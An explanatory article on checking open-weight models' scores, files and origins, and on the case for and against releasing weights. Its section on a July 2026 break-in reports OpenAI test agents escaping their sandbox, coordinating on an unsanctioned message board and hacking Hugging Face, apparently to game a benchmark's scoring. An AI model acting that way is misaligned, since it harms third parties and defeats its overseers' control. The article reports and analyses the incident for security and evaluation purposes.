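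The most expensive models to test are closed. Open-weight models are often cheaper, but at GLM-5.3's average of $3.99 per task on a software-engineering test, 500 tasks would cost about $2,000, and five runs would cost about $10,000. The scaffold also affects the cost. On GAIA, one agent scored 28.5% for $2,828, while another scored 57.6% for $1,686. Someone checking a developer's score can't switch to a cheaper scaffold, because the result would no longer be comparable.

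A tester can save money on question-and-answer tests by using fewer questions. Researchers cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 carefully chosen ones and could still estimate a model's score to within about 2%. That is accurate enough to find a broken chat template but not to settle a dispute over one point. For agent benchmarks, the best methods reduce the cost only by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

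From 2023 to 2025, Hugging Face itself tested models that users submitted to its Open LLM Leaderboard. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the project began when one of the company's teams tried to compare several published models and found that their scores came without reproducible code. Hugging Face tested every model with the same questions and hardware, using one fixed version of EleutherAI's harness. When EleutherAI later changed some tasks, people using newer versions got scores that differed from the leaderboard's.

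Each leaderboard entry included the model's commit hash and numerical precision, so the same model could appear in both 16-bit and 4-bit versions, according to Hugging Face's *FAQ*. Users could flag models that had been trained on the test questions. In 2024, Hugging Face replaced all the tests because models had become too good at the old ones, some had probably been trained on the answers, and some questions contained errors. The new version showed scores on a scale where guessing earned zero. GPQA has four choices per question, so a raw score of 40% became (40 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 20%. Switching the archived leaderboard to raw scores allows a fairer comparison with a model card.

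The leaderboard had tested over 11,000 models by the time it closed, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*. In March 2025, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that it was being retired and recommended leaderboards run by others, arguing that it was more sustainable to "share the load" than to depend on one company. Limited computing time may have contributed too, since the tests used spare time on Hugging Face's research computers and users had to vote on which models went first. One user complained that small developers had lost the place where they could compare their models with official results.

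### Scores in the model's repository

In February 2026, Hugging Face introduced a system that collects scores without rerunning them. The scores come from model cards, papers and evaluation sites, according to Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026).

The benchmark's maintainers add a file called eval.yaml to its repository. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* requires the file to include a name, a description and at least one task with an identifier. The maintainers can specify a harness. If they choose Inspect, they have to describe how to prompt the model and score its answers. In the example for Humanity's Last Exam, the file contains the prompt and names OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. But it sets no temperature or token limit for the model, and o3-mini is a closed model that OpenAI could withdraw. Hugging Face must also approve each benchmark before it joins the system.

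Scores go into the model's own repository, in a folder called .eval_results. This is a complete entry:

```
- dataset:
    id: Idavidrein/gpqa
    task_id: gpqa_diamond
  value: 0.412
```

Only the dataset, task and value are required. The submitter can also add the benchmark's revision, the date of the test, a link to the source, a token for verified runs and free-text notes. There is no documented field for the model revision, the temperature, the token limit or the number of runs, so these have to go in the notes or the linked source. If the submitter leaves out the date, the hub uses the upload date, which can make an old result look new.

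Even the value can be ambiguous. Hugging Face's examples include a fraction, 0.412 for GPQA, and a percentage, 20.90 for Humanity's Last Exam. On a very hard test, a reader might not know whether 0.9 means 90% or 0.9%. The article with the Qwen3-8B script suggests the note "Pass@4" for its sample score. If that means success in any of four attempts, the score shouldn't be ranked with single-attempt scores, but only someone who reads the note would know that.

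### Badges and deletions

Anyone can submit a score for any model through a pull request. The score appears on the model page and in the benchmark's ranking before the model's owner has accepted it. Scores can have four badges:

| Badge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| verified | The test ran on HF Jobs with Inspect, and the entry has a valid token |
| community | The score comes from a pull request that is still open |
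| leaderboard | Link to the benchmark's page |
| source | Link to evaluation logs or another source |

The leaderboard and source badges are only links, and the source may be the developer's own paper. A score no longer qualifies for the community badge once the model's owner accepts the pull request. After that, readers have to check the repository's history to find out who submitted the score.

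A verified badge shows that a real run produced the score. The launch post's claim that badges "prove that the results can be reproduced" is too strong, because nobody else has to have repeated the run, and the person who ran it may work for the model's developer. The stated conditions also don't prevent someone from running the test five times and submitting the best result. Scores from benchmarks that use a harness other than Inspect, such as MathArena's version of the AIME exam, seem to be ineligible for the badge.

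If a model's owner disputes a score, they can close the pull request, which removes the score from the page. Owners need some protection, since a competitor could submit a false result. But owners can also remove an accurate result that embarrasses them. A tester should therefore keep a copy of the result and logs somewhere the owner doesn't control.

Benchmark maintainers can also hide a model from their ranking, which removes its results for that benchmark from the public model page too. Hugging Face apparently added this option during the year, since the March version of *Evaluation Results* doesn't mention it.

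### Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever, the database behind the HELM comparison, stores much more information about each score. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched it in the same month as Hugging Face's system. The coalition also runs the Evaluation Cards site, which draws on this database. Reuel and colleagues used the site for their audit.

Each record follows a fixed layout, or schema, with sections for:

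- who reported the score, and whether they developed the model
- the model, and the provider or software that ran it
- settings such as the temperature
- the result, including what the measure means, its range and whether higher is better
- optionally, a separate file with the individual questions and answers, including an agent's tool calls

The explanation of the measure can prevent false comparisons. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text. Testers often use it to see how much compression has harmed a model. If L is the total prediction error over the text, two common versions are:

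perplexity per token = e^(L / number of tokens)

perplexity per word = e^(L / number of words)

Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word on the same text. Someone who compared a compressed copy's score per word with the original's score per token would think that compression had badly damaged the model.

Contributors can create records with converters, some of which translate the logs of HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect, while others import scores from leaderboards. Another program then checks that each record has the required fields and the right types of data, but not whether the score is correct. Contributors may leave unknown settings blank, because Batzner and colleagues wanted to include older results that would fail a stricter standard.

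The project also handles disputes differently from Hugging Face. If two groups report different scores for a model, both stay in the database. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, nobody can delete or quietly overwrite a record, and corrections are added separately.

By May 2026, the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, many of them variations on popular ones. It later grew to about 229,000 results. IBM Research estimates that reproducing them would cost up to $370,000, excluding agent tests, reasoning models and repeated runs. Coverage is uneven, as five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems. The schema only partly fits tests that use pictures, human votes or several models working together. A reviewer notes in the coalition's *Review summary* that an average over a set of tests looks the same as a score on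 one benchmark.

Most records still lack important settings. Batzner and colleagues averaged across 31 source formats, giving each equal weight, and found that 23% of records list the temperature and 27% the provider or platform. If one format has 99,000 records without a temperature and another has 1,000 with one, this method gives 50%, although only 1% of the records include it. Counted by record, the platform is known in only 2%. IBM Research's article puts this 2% next to the 23% for temperature, which makes platforms seem much less well documented than temperatures. When formats are weighted equally, the figures are close, at 27% for platforms and 23% for temperatures.

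Contributors can send their results to both systems. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a converter that writes the short file for the model's repository and adds a source link to the full record. It works for four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K. Before submitting, it looks for existing scores for the same model and task, including those in open pull requests, and flags any that differ. Readers can follow the "EvalEval" source badge to whatever settings the contributor supplied.

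### Two meanings of "verified"

The Evaluation Cards site also marks some scores as verified. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*, a result gets the mark if it comes from a Hugging Face account that belongs to the organisation submitting it. Hugging Face's own badge depends instead on where and how the test ran.

If Alibaba uploaded the scores from its own model card through its official account, they would qualify as verified on Evaluation Cards, even if nobody else had seen the test. If a student with no organisation reran one of those tests on HF Jobs with Inspect, the result could be verified on Hugging Face but not on Evaluation Cards. Neither mark requires two parties to get the same score. The coalition also calls Hugging Face's badge "independently verified", which is confusing because developers can apparently earn it by testing their own models.

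It is unclear how many scores have each badge. Hugging Face's documentation, its launch post and the coalition's guide give no totals. In the guide, the coalition asks all developers and evaluators to submit their results but doesn't name any that already do. A model's score in Every Eval Ever doesn't prove that its developer takes part, because volunteers also copy scores from papers and leaderboards. Other programs can read the scores in Hugging Face's own system, so an outsider could count the badges and check which are on the large laboratories' models.

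## Checking the files, the model's origin and the developer's other claims

Besides rerunning a benchmark, a reader can check whether the files are the ones the developer published, whether they are safe to open and, to some extent, which older model they came from. The checks on files take the least effort and prove the least, because a model can pass all of them even if it is useless or its developer is dishonest.

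### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents. Hugging Face displays a 64-character SHA-256 hash for each large file. After downloading the first of GLM-5.3's 141 weight files, a user can compute its hash with this command:

`sha256sum model-00001-of-00141.safetensors`

Changing a single weight would produce a completely different hash, so if the downloaded file's hash matches the one on the page, the files are identical for all practical purposes. But an attacker who controls the page can replace both the file and the hash. The comparison is more useful if the user saved the hash earlier or got it from another source, such as the developer's own website.

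A digital signature also links the files to the signer's identity. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, explains the method. The developer's software hashes every file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list with a private key. The user's software checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares them with the list. One signature covers the whole set because, if each file were signed separately, someone could combine the current weights with an outdated chat template and each file would still pass.

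An attacker who breaks into a hub can't forge the developer's signature without the key. But the signature won't reveal changes an employee made to the weights before they were signed, so CoSAI recommends signing a model straight after training and again at publication.

Developers can also sign statements about a model, including its benchmark scores. The signature proves who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but the score can still be wrong. CoSAI says users who catch a false statement should trust that signer less in future.

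NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has worked with Google to build the same signing standard into Kaggle, Google's hub. On Hugging Face, publishers can sign individual commits.

### Weight files that run code

Weight files saved in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data, can run a program on the user's computer as soon as the user opens them. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the data, and those instructions can import a function and call it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this by adding an instruction to run a line of code to a file that contains a short message. Anyone who loads the file runs that line and then gets the message. In a real attack, the code could copy the user's passwords while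 the model loads and works normally.

GLM-5.3's weight files use the safetensors format, which has no such instructions. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a file contains only a header of at most 100 megabytes and the model's weights, which the loading software copies into memory. A flaw in the loading software could still be dangerous, so Hugging Face and two partners paid for an outside security audit. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found some imprecise wording in the format's specification but no critical flaw that would let a file run code.

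Safetensors is now the default on Hugging Face, but pickle hasn't gone away. *DITTO* (2026) covers 10,023 popular repositories that publishers had recently created. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files, 9,544 in total. Hugging Face's scanner had results for 8,859 of the files:

| Scanner's label | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 65.9% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 33.8% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |

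The scanner lists the functions that a pickle file imports, without running the file, and highlights suspicious ones. A "caution" label is weak evidence of an attack because code inside weight files is not always malicious, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. Hugging Face describes its own scanner as "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final check to the user, so a "safe" label isn't a guarantee.

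Many publishers who convert a model to safetensors leave the old pickle file in the repository. *PickleBall* (2025) found that repositories with both formats had 1.70 billion downloads a month. In the Transformers library, setting `use_safetensors=True` prevents the pickle version from loading.

The setting protects users only from code in the weight files, not from separate programs like the Python files in Kimi K3's repository. Safetensors also can't prevent harmful behaviour that someone has trained into the weights, such as writing insecure programs whenever a certain phrase appears in a request.

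### Abandoned account names

Programs usually request a model by its account name and model name, such as zai-org/GLM-5.3. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, September 2025) showed that when an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same name. An attacker could then upload a different model under the old address, and programs that requested the old model would download the new one.

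When an organisation moves a model to another account, for instance after a merger, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so users' programs keep working. If the organisation then deletes its old account and an attacker registers the name, the redirect ends and requests to the old address return the attacker's files. Users might notice if a model disappeared and their programs stopped working, but in this case they would have no such warning.

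Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two large cloud services that both offered models whose original accounts no longer existed. They registered some of those account names and uploaded models with hidden code, which gave them access to the machines where they deployed the models. On Vertex AI, that access was limited to an isolated container. The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose accounts have disappeared and blocks their deployment.

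A program that requests a specific commit hash is well protected, because the attacker's new repository doesn't contain that commit and the download fails. A signature check would also catch the change if the user's software accepts only the original developer's key.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, when they escaped from their test environment and uploaded a malicious dataset to the hub. The dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes datasets, one of which let the agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

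On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small web applications on the hub. It had also checked its published software packages and found them clean. It did not yet know whose model was behind the attack or whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

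Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline, and *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary. According to the summary, the agents accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to hacking benchmarks, and read some records of searches within datasets. The company found that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

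The agents reached more of the company's own systems than the five datasets. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the timeline also lists an internal database, production servers and a few source-code repositories. The agents obtained permission to change code, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in its released software.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the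 scoring software. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions.

The METR report doesn't confirm that the hub's models were untouched, because the extent of the security breach was outside the agreed scope. The finding that they were untouched is based on Hugging Face's own investigation, which outside specialists supported. Users who had saved a model's hashes before July could compare their downloads with those hashes. If the developer had signed the model, checking the signature would also reveal any change made after signing.

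### Counting the weights

A reader can check a model's claimed size from its configuration file, without running the model. The file for Qwen3-8B, the small Alibaba model from the rerun example, gives these values:

- 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary
- 4,096 numbers to represent each token inside the model
- 36 layers
- 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, each with 128 numbers
- 12,288 units in each layer's feed-forward block

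Heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately. In Qwen3-8B, each feed-forward block has three tables of weights. The model also has one table for reading tokens and another for predicting them.

| Part | Calculation | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Input table | 151,936 × 4,096 | 622.3 |
| Output table | 151,936 × 4,096 | 622.3 |
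| Attention heads | 36 × 4,096 × (4,096 + 1,024 + 1,024 + 4,096) | 1,509.9 |
| Feed-forward blocks | 36 × 3 × 4,096 × 12,288 | 5,435.8 |
| Scaling factors | 36 × (2 × 4,096 + 2 × 128) + 4,096 | 0.3 |
| Total | | 8,190.7 |

In the attention row, 4,096 is 32 heads times 128 numbers, and 1,024 is 8 heads times 128. The total is 8.19 billion weights, which matches the "8B" in the name.

The number of weights doesn't show who trained the model. Developers often reuse a published architecture, so two unrelated models can have identical configurations and the same number of weights.

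### Testing for a common origin

Publishers often leave out where a model came from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6% of 1.92 million Hugging Face models named a base model in their metadata. Some of the others were trained from scratch, so they had no base model to name. For the rest, a file hash can't identify the base model, because even brief further training changes the hash.

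Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues developed a statistical test for whether two models were trained separately in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). The test relies on the order of the units in a feed-forward block. Swapping units 5 and 900, along with all their connections, doesn't change the model's answers, so the order depends on the random numbers at the start of training. Two models trained separately therefore have unrelated orders, while a fine-tuned model normally keeps the order of its base model.

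To compare models A and B, the tester measures how similar their weights are, unit by unit. The tester then shuffles the units of B many times and measures the similarity again after each shuffle:

p = (1 + shuffled copies at least as similar to A as the original B) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If none of 99 shuffles is as similar as the original, p = 1/100. This is because, if the models were unrelated, the original order would be just another random order, with a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. The result doesn't depend on what data the developers used. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

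Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the model's units before publishing it. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another test, based on how units respond to text. In many models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone who moves the unit has to move both. The tester matches the units of A and B using one set, then again using the other. If the models are related, the two matchings agree. This test gives no exact probability, but it can work between models of different sizes. The researchers used it to identify which parts of Llama 3.1 8B were reused by Meta to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

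If the weights are private, testers can compare only outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena measured how often two models choose the same next token, and compared the result with the agreement between unrelated models. On collections of more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, 90% to 95% of the pairs their method flagged were related, and it found 80% to 90% of the related pairs. Because 5% to 10% of the flagged pairs were unrelated, a public accusation would need other evidence as well.

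A shared tokenizer is weaker evidence still, because developers openly reuse one another's tokenizers.

### Two disputes over origin

In May 2024, three students in the United States released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. Users noticed that its structure and code closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a Chinese model, with some names changed. The students replied that they had used only the Chinese model's tokenizer. The shared code alone could have had an innocent explanation, but the MiniCPM team then showed that Llama3-V could read characters from ancient bamboo strips and made the same mistakes as the team's own model. The team had scanned and labelled the strips itself and had never published the data, so this ability was very hard to explain unless Llama3-V used MiniCPM's weights. Two of the students apologised, and the model was withdrawn.

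In January 2026, the Korean company Upstage rebutted a claim that its model Solar Open 100B came from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage had built the model for a government programme that required developers to train their models from scratch. Ko Suk-hyun, the head of another Korean AI company, made the claim because the scaling factors in the two models' layers were extremely similar. Upstage invited critics to a public meeting, where it showed its training logs and earlier checkpoints. It also argued that unrelated models have similar scaling factors. Ko apologised within days.

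Ko had used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are exactly proportional. Scaling factors usually start at 1 and stay positive. For two long, unrelated lists with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ:

cosine similarity ≈ μ² / (μ² + σ²)

Two unrelated lists with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 have a similarity of 1/1.04, or about 0.96. Subtracting the mean from each list first would bring it down to about zero. A similarity score therefore has to be compared with scores for models known to be unrelated. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, the shuffled copies provide that comparison.

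### What the weights do not reveal

Even a perfect test of origin leaves many of a developer's claims unchecked.

| Claim | What an outsider can do with the weights | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Get the model to repeat some texts it has memorised | The rest of the data |
| Computing power used | Count the weights | How much text the developer trained them on |
| Number of training runs | Examine the published checkpoint | Failed or discarded runs |
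| No distillation | Compare outputs with another model's | Whether the similarity came from copying |
| Safety tests performed | Run new tests | Whether the developer ran any, and the results |

For computing power, a common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Alibaba reports training Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. For Qwen3-8B, that puts training compute at an estimated 6 × 8.19 billion parameters × 36 trillion tokens, or about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Training on half as much text would halve this estimate without changing the size of the files.

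Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. US agencies have accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. The new model can start from its own random weights, so a test for shared weights won't detect distillation. Similar answers from the two models are only a hint of it, because the web is full of text written by popular AI models and a developer can train on it by accident. Chae and colleagues point out that users then can't tell whether a model's way of refusing requests came from its developer or from the model it learned from.

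*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that only 7.1% of the models it examined listed any training datasets in their metadata. Nobody can confirm from the weights that such a list is complete.

### Secure hardware and mathematical proofs

Some chips can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or change. The chip then signs a record of what it ran. For a benchmark, the record could contain hashes of the weights, the questions and the harness, along with the score. Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, but not the developer who ran the test.

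In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that confidential computing slowed typical requests to language models by less than 7%, and had almost no effect on the speed of the largest model they tried, which had 70 billion weights. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that runs safety benchmarks this way and tested it with Llama 3.1.

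A zero-knowledge proof lets readers check which model produced an answer without trusting the chip it ran on. The developer publishes a value that commits it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then computes a proof that those weights produced a particular answer, and anyone can check the proof quickly. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proofs for a model with 13 billion weights that each took up to 15 minutes to compute and were smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, one proof for each of the 198 questions on GPQA Diamond would take about two days. Running a model of that size on the same questions without proofs would take minutes if the answers were short.

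Anyone who doubts an open-weight model's score can rerun the test, so these methods are more useful where something is secret. For example, a benchmark's owner could keep the questions private, or an inference provider could prove that it runs the official weights. Neither method can detect whether a model saw the test questions during training.

Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million weights. Qwen3-8B is about 800 times larger, and training a language model takes many thousands of steps.

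### Outside auditors

An auditor with access to a developer's records could directly examine the training data, discarded runs and safety tests. The METR investigation gives an idea of the resources needed, although it dealt with an incident rather than a model card. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits, mostly to have AI models read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI provided the credits free, and the three accepted no payment for the work.

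Wijk and colleagues agreed on the seven questions with OpenAI in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also depended on OpenAI for the data. They had planned to stay two days, but the first set of transcripts was incomplete, and they substantially revised the report after each of two further visits.

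## Whether to publish weights: risks, benefits and safety testing

If auditors find a dangerous fault in an open-weight model after its release, it may be too late to contain it, because the developer can't recall the copies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists developers' inability to recall models or monitor their use among the properties that distinguish open models from closed ones.

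A hub can delete a repository, but this only stops new downloads. Weights can spread even when a release is limited. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing networks.

A developer who can't ban users or block new kinds of attack has to rely mainly on training the model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can often undo this training, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

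Developers can't undo the release of a model's weights, but they can withhold the weights at first and publish them later.

### Marginal risk

A model that explains how a famous computer virus worked adds little danger if an encyclopedia explains it too. Kapoor and colleagues therefore focus on marginal risk, the risk that releasing weights adds to what people could already do without them. Their framework has six steps:

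1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Work out how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could still be right, but on their own they didn't show that open models increase the risk.

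Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because they knew of no criminals who had successfully used open models for this. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had made such images easy for non-experts to produce, many people had already been harmed, and some of the models could run on a phone.

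### Applying the framework to a cyberattack

Models have become much better at hacking since that assessment in early 2024. Suppose a small criminal group has a stolen password for a company's network and wants to use a model to take over the rest of the network.

Groups that attack companies' computer systems don't need open-weight models. Free tools have long helped attackers find flaws, and attackers could also try a closed model, although developers of closed models monitor their users. A company has to guard against every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that works. Companies use several layers of security so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, and some pay outsiders to report flaws.

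For evidence of added risk, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. They also ran ExploitBench, the test of writing software attacks, for which The Decoder gives the exact scores:

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | 24.4% |
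| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 32.2% |
| Leading US models (closed) | 28.5 | 76.2% |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Four commercially available closed models had already completed it, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the leading US models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

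The testers switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public can use those models only with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. These results may therefore make the risk K3 adds look smaller than it is. Estimating that marginal risk would require comparing K3 with what criminals can actually get from a closed model, which the joint assessment doesn't do.

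Cost matters too, because criminals can try repeatedly. If K3 succeeds one time in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. On a real network, the early failures might set off alarms. The 65% figure is also very rough, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

Defenders can use the same models. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot AI argues that open weights help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Kapoor and colleagues based their low rating partly on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Some defenders do have better access. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5, reportedly the strongest hacking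 model, only to a small number of enterprises so that they can repair important software. A small company outside that programme benefits only after its suppliers publish the repairs and it installs them.

The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for triggering an alarm, and its designers had built in a route to the end. The results are therefore much stronger evidence of a threat to small, poorly protected networks than of a threat to a well-defended bank. For those small networks, the marginal risk no longer looks as low as it did in 2024.

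### Small steps that add up

The framework has a weakness when developers apply it to one release at a time. If m₁ is the risk added by the first release, m₂ the risk added by the second, and so on, then:

total added risk = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ

Suppose each new model raises the success rate of some attack by two percentage points over the best model already available. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the rate has risen by 20 points. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) warns of this cumulative effect and recommends considering absolute risk as well as the increase over existing models.

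Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### The case for release

Kapoor and colleagues make the most detailed case for publishing weights. Several of the 25 co-authors worked for organisations that promote open models, such as Hugging Face, Meta and Mozilla, but the paper also describes where the benefits fall short.

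Supporters of publishing weights argue that researchers need them to study how a model works inside and how its safeguards fail. Researchers can also use downloaded weights to rerun experiments and benchmarks independently. Before K3's weights came out, UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests because of the way the model was hosted.

Developers can give trusted testers private access instead of publishing the weights. That may be enough for a government institute, but the developer then decides whom to trust. Published weights let people expose the problems with Reflection 70B and Llama 4 Maverick. Kapoor and colleagues write that weights alone aren't enough for some research, such as tracing a model's biases to its training data.

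Privacy is another reason to publish weights, since a hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. The hospital loses this benefit if it uses an inference provider, and few hospitals could run a model as large as K3 themselves. Smaller models are more practical. Mozilla describes one that runs on East African farmers' phones and diagnoses diseased cassava leaves without a signal.

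Open models are also cheaper, which benefits criminals as well as other users. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best open model scored three points below the best closed one on a combined index, at 60% of the price. AISI compared the costs of open and closed models on hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

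A low price per token doesn't always make a project cheap. In Mozilla's survey, 27% of developers named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, and open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Prices can also rise, as DeepSeek's did in August, but customers can then switch to another provider of the same weights, which they can't do with a closed model.

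Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian emphasizes ownership most, citing a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Kapoor and colleagues argue that with a closed model, one company decides which requests are acceptable, and that if thousands of products depend on that model, they may all share its faults.

Users of open-weight models still depend on a few chip manufacturers and on the few organisations that can afford to train a large model. Eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those came from China. A company that switches to open-weight models may be swapping one small group of suppliers for another. But if a supplier closes or changes its terms, the company can keep running the copy it has.

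### The case against release

In 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some future models might be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. AISI is more neutral. It lists benefits of open weights but considers the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" when a model has dangerous abilities.

Supporters of release reply that keeping weights private doesn't make a model safe. OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's team analysed the attack with the open-weight GLM-5.2 after closed models had refused to help, which is a strong example of open weights helping defenders. But OpenAI had records of what its agents did, which outside investigators could study. If criminals had run an open-weight model on their own machines, investigators might have had no such records.

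A separate objection is that developers can't make users adopt fixes, which matters even if the first users are all honest. If a developer discovers a year after release that a model gives dangerous help in a language nobody had tested, it can upload a better version, but attackers can keep using the old one.

Developers still have some influence through inference providers, which know which models they run. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers and providers could cooperate on monitoring. This would work best for huge models such as K3, because a small gang is unlikely to own the 20 or more chips it needs. It would work less well if the gang rented ordinary cloud computers, whose owners may not know what runs on them, and hardly at all for a model that fits on a laptop.

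A third worry is that competition leaves less time for safety testing. Fortune reports that analysts hadn't expected a Chinese model as strong as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027, but Moonshot announced K3 in July 2026. A developer that expects a rival to publish an equally capable model within weeks gains less by spending those weeks on safety tests. The marginal-risk argument can make this worse, because whoever publishes second can argue that its model adds little risk beyond the first release.

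Competition also produces the lower prices and wider choice that supporters want, and some developers still take precautions despite it. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights so that security partners could test the model first, and Moonshot deliberately weakened its next model's hacking skills.

### What the open–closed lag shows

Releasing a new open-weight model might seem to add little if closed models can already do everything it can. One way to test this argument is to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

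On the combined index that Raschka uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which was released 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights. By 3 December 2026, that score was 93 days old, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368. A lag measured this way grows daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

The lags at release show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

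Mozilla used the length of tasks that models can complete instead. Leading closed models handled tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones did, and the length that closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore:

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Supporters of release can point out that, with a lag of 64 days, K3.1 Pro gave the public few abilities that paying customers didn't already have. Holding back weights might also delay criminals by only a few months, until another developer published something similar.

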